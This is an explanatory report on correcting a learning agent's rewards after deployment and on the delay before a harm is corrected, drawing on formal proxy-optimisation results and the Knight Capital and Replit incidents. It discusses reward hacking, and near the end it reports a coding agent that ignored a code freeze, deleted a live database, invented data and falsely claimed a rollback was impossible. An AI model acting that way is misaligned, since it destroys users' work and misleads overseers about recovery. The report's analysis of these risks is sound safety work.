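# Irreversible harm and the delay in correcting an AI agent's rewards

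## The proposal to correct an agent's rewards as people complain

Reward correction is a way to keep an AI agent's behaviour acceptable after its makers deploy it. The agent learns from the results of its actions. When people object to those results, their objections change how the agent scores them, and the agent gradually learns to act differently. David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, made this method part of their case for a new generation of agents that would learn mostly by acting in the world, and much less from human writing and ratings. They expect people to recognise a badly chosen reward by its effects and correct it as the agent learns.

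Whether the proposal works depends a good deal on timing. A correction changes only what the agent does next, and some damage, such as an overdose or the loss of records that nobody had copied, is complete before anyone complains.

Both men are now trying to build such agents. Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*), and Google Cloud supplies its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Sutton has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They describe their plan for agents that never stop learning in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

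### Rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI Silver and Sutton are known for, is learning by trial and error. The agent receives an observation of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. This cycle then repeats. The *reward function* is the rule that determines the reward from what happened. The *policy* is the agent's learned way of choosing actions, which *AI Safety 101* defines more formally as a function from states to actions. If r₁, r₂, r₃, … are the rewards at successive steps, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, usually giving later rewards less weight.

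An agent's policy chooses its actions. The reward function affects those choices only through learning, by determining which habits grow stronger and which fade. After a designer changes the reward function, the agent therefore keeps its old habits until the algorithm has processed enough new experience under the new rewards.

Designers often get the reward wrong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an early example, in which a video-game agent averaged 20 percent more points than human players while behaving in a way its makers had not intended. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on the stated reward in a way its designer did not want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* identifies one common cause: people write rewards that mix their goal with the means they believe will lead to it. An agent that follows such a reward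 as written will pursue the means even where they no longer serve the goal.

### How the design works

Silver and Sutton see it as a limit of language models that little or nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. An *experiential agent* would have one long stream of actions and observations, running for months or years, and would keep learning throughout. Their examples include a health assistant that follows a user's sleep, activity and diet through wearable devices, and a science agent that works for a long time on a new material. These agents would also act directly by running code, operating computers through the same interface that people use, and controlling instruments such as a telescope or a robotic arm in a laboratory.

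Silver and Sutton note that a single step in the long stream may bring no immediate benefit, or may even do short-term damage, and still contribute to success later. Most worthwhile plans include such steps, as when training for a race hurts. So someone watching the agent who sees things get worse cannot tell straight away whether it has gone wrong or is partway through a good plan.

Silver and Sutton propose that an agent use *grounded rewards*, which it computes from signals in its environment such as heart rate, exam results, profit, error rates and carbon dioxide levels. At present, an expert typically rates a model's proposed answer before anyone has tried it. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement, and they object that it limits the agent to strategies the expert already appreciates. People can also supply grounded rewards if they report an effect. For example, someone who has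 eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, while an expert who has only read the recipe is guessing.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that no single signal of this kind amounts to what a user wants. They sketch one possible solution, a reward function that adapts to the user. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number, the reward. If the user asks the agent to "improve my fitness", the network might return some function of heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might return exam results. The user gives feedback during learning, for instance by reporting how satisfied they are, and this feedback fine-tunes the network so that it picks better signals or weighs them differently.

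Suppose the fitness network gives heavy weight to steps at first. The agent recommends long walks, then runs. Steps go up, resting heart rate comes down, and the reward rises. After some weeks the user's knee begins to hurt and they rate their satisfaction lower. The network shifts weight away from steps, perhaps towards sleep or the user's reports of pain, and the agent, now learning from a different reward, starts recommending swimming. In Marklund and colleagues' terms, the first reward had treated steps as an end when they were a means.

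Silver and Sutton describe the arrangement as optimisation on two levels. They do so in words, but a little notation makes the structure easier to see. Let φ stand for the adjustable settings of the reward network, and r_φ for the reward it produces:

- Lower level: the agent learns the policy π(φ) that maximises the expected total of r_φ.
- Upper level: the system adjusts φ so as to maximise the user's satisfaction with π(φ).

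The user judges φ only through their experience of the agent it produces. To find out whether a new setting is an improvement, the system has to let the agent learn under it, act on what it has learned, and wait for the user to react. The upper level therefore necessarily runs slower than the lower one. Silver and Sutton see an advantage in using a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning, and for cost and capability it surely is one. But it also means that the agent takes many actions for each human judgement.

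### The safety claim and its hedges

Silver and Sutton write that experiential learning will increase certain safety risks. Agents that act on their own over long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene, so they require a high degree of trust and responsibility. Agents that move away from human ways of thinking may also be harder to interpret. Silver and Sutton think a safe transition will surely need further research.

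Silver and Sutton also see some possible benefits. Unlike a fixed system, an experiential agent can adapt when its surroundings change. It could also recognise that its behaviour is causing people concern, dissatisfaction or distress, and change that behaviour. The reward function can adapt too, and they write that misaligned reward functions "can often be incrementally corrected over time by trial and error." Their example is the paperclip maximiser, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because making them is its only goal. In their version, signs of human concern could lead to a change in the reward function before paperclip production consumes all of the Earth's resources. They compare this with the way people set goals for one another and revise them when they see someone gaming the system or neglecting long-term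 well-being. They add that, as with human goal-setting, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment."

Silver and Sutton say only that rewards can "often" be corrected, which leaves room for some that never are. Correction by "trial and error" also means that errors happen first, and when an agent acts in the world, its errors affect people. The paperclip example is less reassuring than it seems, because it only requires the correction to come before the agent has used up the planet. An agent could ruin a company or a river well before then. Some critics object at a more basic level. Steven Byrnes, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the design has no working solution to alignment at all. But even if Silver and Sutton are right that people will usually find a better reward eventually, that doesn't settle how much harm the agent could do first.

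Silver's spoken version of the idea is a little bolder. On Google DeepMind's podcast in April 2025, the presenter Hannah Fry pointed out to him that an agent rewarded for a low resting heart rate does best when the heart rate is zero. Silver answered that a person would give feedback that they were starting to feel uncomfortable, and the system would change its mix of measures, perhaps by adding anxiety to heart rate. He applied the same reasoning to paperclips, saying that a system with human well-being as its overall goal would switch to a different combination "the moment" its output began to distress people. He also said that he did not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained.

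There is almost no delay in correcting the rewards in that account. In Fry's example, if the user's heart slows over several weeks, the user can report dizziness and fatigue while the system still has time to change course. But if one bad recommendation stops the heart, the user can't complain. Silver's answer relies on harm that builds gradually and that people feel as it builds.

Silver and Sutton mention one more benefit, which is that the slowness of physical experience "may provide a natural brake" on the pace of AI self-improvement. A new drug, for example, needs trials, which take time however well the molecule is designed. This seems right, but it concerns how fast agents become more capable, and an agent of fixed ability can still do harm quickly. Many of the actions in their proposal are digital, and the slowness of the physical world does little to limit those. Slow consequences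 also delay objections, because if a treatment takes a year to show its effects, the people who might object to it have to wait a year too.

### Wiener's warning of 1960

The worry about timing is much older than the proposal. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that because people build machines, they can step in at any moment and change what the machines do. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at MIT who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. He could already point to a checkers program that learned to outplay its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction.

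Wiener wrote that machines are open to human criticism in theory, but that the criticism may have no effect until long after it is relevant. A person needs both the power to intervene and the knowledge that it is time to do so. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he cannot stand because he gets no signals from his body about its position. Similarly, the owner of a machine that works through its data faster than anyone can follow has an off switch within reach but no way of knowing when to press it.

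Wiener's bottle factory resembles a small-scale paperclip maximiser and predates that example by four decades. The owner programs the factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The harm builds slowly, and the owner could have shut the factory on any day of those six months if he had known he needed to. Wiener's argument therefore covers slow harms as well as quick ones, and he said that trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

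He also described a case in which trial and error fails completely. Soldiers might one day want a learning machine to decide when to launch a nuclear war. It could not learn this from real wars, because humanity would probably be wiped out before there were enough of them to train it. The designers would have to use war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules at the cost of national survival.

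Wiener concluded that if a machine's action is so "fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it is finished, they had better be quite sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want. Silver and Sutton could agree with this. They think the condition won't hold in a great many cases, because the agent's work will be gradual enough for people to see where it is heading and adjust. The dispute is over how common the fast, irrevocable cases are and how much harm they do. Settling it requires examining particular kinds of harm and measuring how quickly they happen.

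### What happens between a harm and its correction

The *correction lag* is the time between a harmful action and the resulting change in the agent's behaviour. The example of the user with the sore knee illustrates its stages.

1. The effect appears. A joint may suffer for weeks before it hurts.
2. Someone notices. The user may put the first twinges down to age.
3. Someone reports the problem and traces it to the agent. New shoes are also a suspect, and so is the staircase at work.
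4. The reward changes. In Silver and Sutton's design this happens through the user's feedback, but one low rating does not reveal which signal was at fault, and the network may need several. Elsewhere a company's staff may have to agree on a new reward.
5. The agent relearns its policy under the new reward.
6. The new policy goes into use.

The lag is the sum of these times, so it depends mostly on the slowest stage. If the effect takes a year to appear, cutting relearning from a week to a minute barely shortens the lag.

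For most AI products in 2026 the last two stages are slow. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton complains that a language model's weights, the numbers in which a network stores what it has learned, never change while people are using it. Javed names two models in the coding tool Cursor as exceptions. As far as he understands it, the company gathers data from many users, then updates the policy once from the whole batch. This works, but users have to wait for the batch, and other users' complaints can outweigh their own. Javed explains that companies don't update the model on each complaint as it comes in because an update on a single example damages much of what the network already knew, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers it "totally curable" by giving each weight its own learning speed and adding new units to the network as it learns, and he hopes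 to have much better methods within a couple of years.

If Oak Lab succeeds, relearning and deployment merge into one continuous process and could become very short. An agent can already adapt more quickly within its current context, without changing its weights, and Silver and Sutton count this as learning. An assistant that reads "my knee hurts" can change its next recommendation in seconds. An agent that watches for signs of distress might also detect a problem before the user thinks to report it. These gains shorten the middle and final stages on the list, but no learning algorithm can shorten the first, which is the wait for the effect to appear.

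### Stopping, correcting and repairing

People who discover a harm can respond in three ways. *Stopping* halts the action, as when the user ignores the running plan, or an operator switches the agent off or takes away its access. *Correcting* changes what the agent will do in future. *Repairing* undoes the damage, in this case through rest, physiotherapy or an operation.

Changing an agent's rewards corrects its policy, but does not stop an action already under way or repair the harm already done to the knee. The correction works through learning, so the agent follows its old policy until it has learned a new one. Stopping the agent is often the fastest of the three responses and allows time for the other two, but it leaves the policy unchanged. An operator who switches the agent back on with the same policy can expect the same behaviour. Repair may be impossible however quickly the agent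 is stopped and corrected. Harm is *irreversible* when no later action can undo it without unacceptable expense or effort. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, since the expense or effort needed can range from trivial to impossibly large.

A simple estimate connects these pieces:

harm before correction = rate of harm × correction lag

lasting harm = harm before correction × share that nobody can repair

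Suppose a hypothetical agent that buys stock for a warehouse overspends by $1,000 a day because its reward is flawed. If the correction takes 30 days, the agent overspends by $30,000. If suppliers then take back four-fifths of the excess goods at full price, the lasting loss is $6,000. A manager who freezes the agent's account on the third day limits the overspend to $3,000 and can then take as long as needed to correct the reward.

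The estimate assumes that harm accrues at a steady rate, which is not always true. If the daily overspend doubles every ten days, the same 30 days cost about $101,000. A longer delay can also increase both the total loss and the share of it that cannot be recovered, for instance if suppliers accept returns for only two weeks.

The multiplication does not work for a harm that happens all at once. If the agent signs a contract that bankrupts the firm, the loss is the same whether the correction takes a minute or a year. The better reward comes too late for the firm and can help only the agent's next owner.

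## A formal model in which the objective is updated in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove in a simple mathematical model that a person can get lasting benefit from an agent with an incomplete objective by replacing that objective often enough. Their proof is probably the strongest formal support for reward correction. The result requires that the agent not change the world too much before the person next steps in. They also prove that if the person never replaces the objective, the agent can leave them worse off without limit.

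### The model

The model contains a human and a robot, which is the paper's word for any AI agent. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, and the human wants more of each. A utility function U turns the list into a single number that measures how good the state is for the human. A second function, C, measures how much of the limited resources a state uses, and only states with C at or below zero are possible. At that limit, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

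The human cannot change the world directly or write down everything they care about, so they give the robot a *proxy*, an objective that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L). The robot moves the world steadily towards states with a higher proxy value until that value can go no higher. The proxy plays the same role as the reward function in Silver and Sutton's design, but the robot in this model has nothing to learn, since it knows from the start how to raise any proxy.

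Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the system's objective.

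Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6.4 each, and the floor is zero for all four. Utility is then 18.8. The robot raises revenue and engagement together, and utility rises until all four attributes stand at 5, where it reaches 20, the highest value the constraint allows. But the robot's proxy is only 10 at that point and could be 14, so the robot keeps taking from diversity and well-being until both are at zero. Utility ends at about 14, well below where it started. In the paper's own simulation, utility also rises, levels off and then drops quickly, and it ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers choose for the proxy.

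### Why a fixed objective goes wrong

By Theorem 1, if the robot's optimisation settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor in that state. To see why, suppose the robot had settled in a state where diversity was still above its floor. It could lower diversity slightly and use the freed resources to raise revenue. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

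This need not be a disaster, because the floors may be high or the missing attributes may matter little. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the damage has no limit. For every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u must be compact, which means roughly that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every utility level u, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that the floor of some missing attribute is low enough.

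Diminishing returns are the usual reason for this. The paper defines the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the extra utility from a small increase in it, divided by the extra resources that the increase uses. In the recommendation example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, revenue is 3 and has a sensitivity of 0.17, while diversity is 6.4 and has a sensitivity of 0.08, so moving resources from diversity to revenue raises utility. Once revenue passes 5, the same trade lowers utility, but the robot keeps making it.

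In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but thinks the second uses the wrong condition, for two reasons. The condition doesn't guarantee harm, since the floors in the real world may not be low enough. In one of his examples, the robot drives one of two attributes to its floor and utility still rises from 4 to about 4.25. The condition also excludes every utility function that has a lower limit, although optimising a proxy can do harm even where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a simpler condition, which is that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today, and every possible state in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than today. Theorem 1 then implies that optimising the proxy to the end leaves people worse off than they are now. This condition is easier to check against a real case, because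 one only has to ask, for example, whether a video site whose community was as miserable as it could be would be worse than the present site, whatever it earned.

Both versions concern a fixed objective, as does a later theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). Silver and Sutton expect the reward to change, so none of these results counts against their view.

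### Replacing the objective at regular intervals

For the positive result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the human step in at regular intervals of length δ. Each time, the human looks at the world's entire history so far, then sends the robot either a proxy, new or unchanged, or an OFF signal. The robot immediately adopts the proxy or stops.

This alone doesn't guarantee that the human benefits, because a robot could raise its proxy by gaining a tiny amount of revenue while destroying an enormous amount of diversity. With such a robot, the human's best policy is to switch it off at once and gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it doesn't waste resources. More exactly, it never moves to a state if another state would give at least as high a proxy value while changing no attribute by more and some attribute by less. An efficient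 robot may still cut diversity, but only to free resources for revenue or engagement.

Theorem 3 then gives a way to choose a proxy. The human picks the J attributes with the highest current sensitivities, which must be strictly higher than those of the remaining attributes. The proxy is the human's true utility function with the remaining attributes held at their present values. By the theorem, there is a neighbourhood around the present state in which any efficient move that raises the proxy also raises true utility.

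This happens because the robot moves resources from attributes where they do little good to attributes where they do more. To a first approximation, the gain is proportional to the distance moved. Sensitivities change along the way, and the resulting error grows with the square of the distance, so the gain exceeds the error over a short enough distance. A reviewer in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) compared this to gradient descent, the standard method of improving a function by taking many small steps in the direction that currently looks best.

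Proposition 4 supplies the condition on timing. If the robot changes the world at a speed of at most ε, then between two interventions it can move the world by at most ε × δ. The human is guaranteed to gain throughout the interval if every state within that distance lies inside the safe neighbourhood:

speed × interval ≤ radius of the safe neighbourhood

Hadfield-Menell made the point less formally in an interview with Imbue, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021). He said that if people can update the proxy "fast enough", it doesn't have to define what they want in the long run, but only has to point toward an improvement on where they are.

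The safe neighbourhood changes size as the robot works. In the recommendation example, with revenue and engagement both at 3, the robot can raise them as far as 6.4 before utility falls below its starting level. With both at 4.9, it can raise them only to about 5.1. The sensitivities are then almost equal and there is little utility left to gain, so a small overshoot cancels the gain. To keep the guarantee, a human has to check more often as utility rises, or slow the robot down.

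The guarantee ends when the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal, which may be well short of the best possible state. To reach that state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a further requirement, that the robot keep every attribute outside the proxy unchanged. The human then names the most and the least sensitive attributes at each step, the robot shifts resources from the least to the most sensitive, and the world converges on the best state. But this requirement is strange in a world that changes by itself. A NeurIPS reviewer gave the example of a growing tree whose height is not in the proxy, so the robot would have to keep cutting it back.

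### What the human must know and the robot must do

This model requires the human to see the value of every attribute at every moment, including community well-being, which the designers left out of the proxy because they could hardly measure it. The human must also know how the sensitivities rank. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that nobody can work out this ranking without the true utility function and the resource constraint. Someone who had the true utility function could simply give it to the robot. Neth likewise objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters, yet the solution assumes that they can. To choose a safe interval, the human would also need some idea of the size of the neighbourhood, which depends on how sharply utility and resource costs curve.

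A partial defence is that the human only needs to rank the options. Someone running a video site may be quite sure that another unit of effort would do more good in moderation than in advertising, without being able to say how much good either would do. Ranking is harder near the optimum, where the options are almost equally good and the safe steps are small.

The robot must be efficient, keep to its speed limit, obey the OFF signal and take up each new proxy without delay. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that it must not hinder the human's ability to change the proxy. An experiential agent fails at least one of these requirements by design, because it has to relearn before it can take up a new proxy. The model includes only one stage of the correction lag, the wait until the human next looks.

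The human in the model also acts earlier than Silver and Sutton's users, who respond once something has got worse. While the conditions of Proposition 4 hold, the world is better at each check than at the one before, and the human changes the objective while things are still improving. There is never any damage to undo, so the result would hold even if damage were permanent. The theorem supports changing an objective before it does harm, which is harder than responding to complaints.

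Neth also discusses a procedure much closer to Silver and Sutton's. People build the best proxy they can and let the agent optimise it. They can't measure utility, but they have a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. When things get worse, they stop the agent, build a better proxy and start again. Neth finds this procedure plausible for public policy and for AI. It requires far less of people than Theorem 3 does, but it also guarantees less. A bad proxy may make things worse from the start, and its effects may also come late and be hard to trace to the agent, as with the sore knee.

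Language-model training provides a rough experimental parallel. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. After enough training, the language model finds answers that score well but that people don't like, which researchers call overoptimisation. A common remedy is to collect new preferences on the latest answers, retrain the reward model and train the language model again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four such rounds on a small language model, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges. Overoptimisation tended to shrink with each round, but for most methods the gains tailed off after the third, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version tested.

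Updating the objective helped, but the results depended on where each round began. Restarting from the original model was reliable, while runs that carried over learning from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. This is worrying for an experiential agent. A bad reward early on might leave habits that a better reward does not remove, and the agent would lose its main advantage if its makers kept resetting it. However, the models were small, the judge was simulated and the task was answering written instructions, so the result is little more than a reason to run the test on agents that learn continuously.

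### A lag and an attribute that cannot recover

A small example invented for this report shows what happens when people act late. It has the same kind of resource constraint as the paper's model but only two attributes, such as a farm's output and the depth of its topsoil. Unlike in the paper's model, people object only after utility has fallen, and the second attribute can go down but never up.

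Let the first attribute be 10 sin(a) and the second 10 cos(a), so that their squares always add up to 100. Utility is the sum of the two attributes, but the robot's proxy includes only the first. The angle a starts at 0, and the robot increases it by 5 degrees a day, which raises the first attribute and lowers the second.

Utility starts at 10 and peaks at 14.14 on day 9, when a is 45 degrees. The human in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would compare the sensitivities and change the proxy that day. People who rely on their experience of the results would notice very little, since utility is only 0.2 lower ten degrees past the peak. If they complain once utility is 1 below the peak, they do so at 66.7 degrees, a little over four days after the peak, and the robot keeps going until the correction takes effect.

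| Speed (degrees a day) | Further lag after the complaint (days) | Angle when the robot changes course | Permanent loss of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 66.7° | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 71.7° | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 76.7° | 2.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 86.7° | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 76.7° | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 86.7° | 3.6 |

The losses are permanent because the second attribute stays where the robot left it. The first attribute is already as high as the resource constraint allows at that point, so even a robot with a perfect objective could not improve the outcome.

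Speed and lag affect the result only through their product. Two days at 5 degrees a day do the same damage as one day at 10. In full,

permanent loss = 14.14 × (1 − cos(21.7° + speed × lag))

where 21.7 degrees is the distance from the peak to the point at which people complain. The loss also grows faster than the lag. At 5 degrees a day, the first day after the complaint adds 0.5 to the loss and the fourth adds 0.8.

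A faster robot provokes complaints sooner. At 10 degrees a day, they come about two days after the peak, because people react to the state of the world, which reaches the same point in half the time. But the people who must then agree on a new objective still take just as long, and the robot covers twice the distance in that time.

If the second attribute can recover, the same delays do much less harm. Once the robot has a better objective, it turns round and goes back to 45 degrees at 5 degrees a day. This takes a little over five days after a 1-day lag and a little over eight after a 4-day lag. Utility then returns to 14.14, so the loss is temporary. People still live in a worse world until then, so the frequency of updates matters even when every change is reversible, as a contributor to the Alignment Newsletter noted about the original model.

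Only the product of the agent's speed and the lag matters, so people who can't react any faster can get the same protection by slowing the agent down. At 2.5 degrees a day, the permanent loss from a 4-day lag is 2.1 instead of 3.6, but the robot takes 18 days to reach the peak instead of 9.

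## Knight Capital's trading losses and a deleted company database

In the topsoil example, people had days to object. Software that trades shares or manages a company's data can do its damage in minutes or seconds. In August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a large American brokerage, traded out of control for about 45 minutes and cost the firm roughly $460 million, which it never got back. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database, but the customer recovered his data.

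The two accidents give figures for how long people have to react when fast software goes wrong, and they help explain what determines the damage when there is almost no time. They don't test reward correction directly, because neither system was an experiential agent. Knight's program followed fixed rules and learned nothing, and Replit's agent ran on a language model.

### The 45 minutes at Knight

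The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems was a router called SMARS, which took a customer's order (the parent order) and sent one or more smaller child orders to exchanges and other trading venues.

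The router contained an old function called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares traded so that Power Peg would stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone had switched Power Peg on after that, it would have kept sending child orders even after the parent order was complete.

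Seven years later, Knight changed the router to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, which was due to start on 1 August 2012. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (an on/off setting) that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, so nobody noticed that the eighth server still held Power Peg.

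At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending a group of Knight's staff emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff did not usually read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession regardless of how many shares it had already traded. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, an average of about 1,500 a second. The trades covered 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares.

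Senior staff saw large positions building up as the market opened, so Knight was better informed than the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, but they didn't know the cause. The positions were collecting in an account that also held positions from other sources. The firm's monitoring tool did not display the account's limit or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market, and they left the router trading while they looked for the fault.

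In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a fault that appears on launch day, but here it made the problem worse, because incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers as well. Anyone who changes an agent's rewards in a hurry, without knowing which signal is at fault, could also make things worse.

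By the time the orders stopped, Knight had $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and in another 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own. According to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012), the router's buying had pushed up the price of many stocks. Knight then had to close its positions, and it seems to have lost the money when it sold these stocks back for less. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) gives the final trading loss as $461.1 million, or about $10 million for each minute that the router ran, plus a charge of $143 million for the damage to Knight's brand and competitive position.

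Knight's shares fell 32 percent that day and another 63 percent the next. On 6 August a group of investors put $400 million into the firm. Knight Capital Group (2012) said that customers and trading partners had lost confidence in it, and that without quick action the resulting shortage of cash would have threatened its ability to continue operating.

### Which trades the exchange cancelled

A stock exchange can undo a trade by cancelling it. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). In those six, it cancelled only trades priced at least 30 percent above or below the day's opening price. The exchange's notice, which NPR (2012) quotes, covered trades between 9:30 and 10:15.

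One of the six was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before and rose above $14. The exchange cancelled trades in it at $4.68 or more, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* (2012). Knight therefore got its money back for any Wizzard shares it bought at $14, but not for any it bought at $4.60, nearly a third above the previous day's close. All trades in the other 142 stocks also stood.

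Knight wanted the exchange to cancel more trades, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by the campaign group Better Markets in *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012). The SEC refused to go beyond the existing rules. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, later said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes across the market. The people on the other side of these trades had bought and sold in good faith. Many could have made further trades that relied on these, so cancelling one trade might have left someone else with an unwanted position.

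Knight's money had gone to other traders, and the exchange could have sent much of it back by cancelling millions of trades. The loss was irreversible because of the cost this would have imposed on people who had nothing to do with the error. Regulators had decided in advance when that cost was too high, and Knight could not reopen the question on the day.

### Limits that act before an order leaves

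Brokers in the United States must block certain orders before they reach the market, not just correct a faulty program after it has traded. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires them to have controls that stop any order that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch orders that look wrong, for instance because of their price or size or because they are duplicates. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

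This rule already applied to Knight on the day of the accident. Knight checked orders before they reached the router but had no adequate check on the orders the router sent out. As the SEC noted, Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison would have shown millions of orders leaving after only 212 had entered.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were building up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, a working limit would have stopped the router within its first second, and Knight could have lost very little.

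Such a limit would have worked without anyone noticing the problem, finding its cause or deciding what to do. But on an unusually busy day, it will block orders that the firm wants to send. Regulators accept this because without a limit, firms would have to rely on people to react to an event that may be over before they understand it.

Trading halts are a second safeguard. The SEC introduced pauses for single stocks after the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which share prices across the market plunged and recovered. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, if the price of a covered stock moves by 10 percent or more within five minutes, the exchange that lists it and every other US market must pause trading in it. The pause lasts at least five minutes, which gives other buyers and sellers time to enter the market and agree on a reasonable price. In a statement reproduced by the law firm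 CMS in *SEC* (2012), Schapiro credited these pauses and the clear rules on cancellation with limiting the effect of Knight's error.

The pauses protected Knight less than they did the market. They respond to price swings, and the router was also trading shares of very large companies such as General Electric and Citigroup, whose prices may not move far enough to trigger a pause even when many orders arrive at once. Exchanges also have market-wide circuit breakers, but the S&P 500 index fell only a little over 4 points that day, too little to trigger them, and soon recovered. At an SEC meeting two months later, people from the industry proposed "kill switches" that would let an exchange cut off a firm whose orders had gone wrong.

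Knight settled the SEC's first case under the market access rule, agreeing to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls (SEC, 2013). The settlement came more than fourteen months after the router's harmful behaviour, which had lasted 45 minutes.

### Replit's agent and the deleted database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, an online community and events business for software company founders. In July 2025 he was building an application with Replit's coding agent and writing about it publicly. He had told the agent not to change any code without his permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. SFist (2025) quotes a standing directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing."

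On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live database. *SNARE* (2026), a paper on coding agents that go beyond their instructions, reports that the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records.

Lemkin had already complained about smaller problems. Tom's Hardware describes his growing frustration over unauthorised changes, overwritten code and invented data, and an apology that the agent wrote at his request. Supporters of reward correction could fairly argue that these faults were a warning, and that an agent that learned from his annoyance might have become more careful before the ninth day. Replit's agent evidently had not become more careful, though it had his instructions and complaints in plain English.

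When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, as he wrote in posts that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that would also reverse changes to a database.

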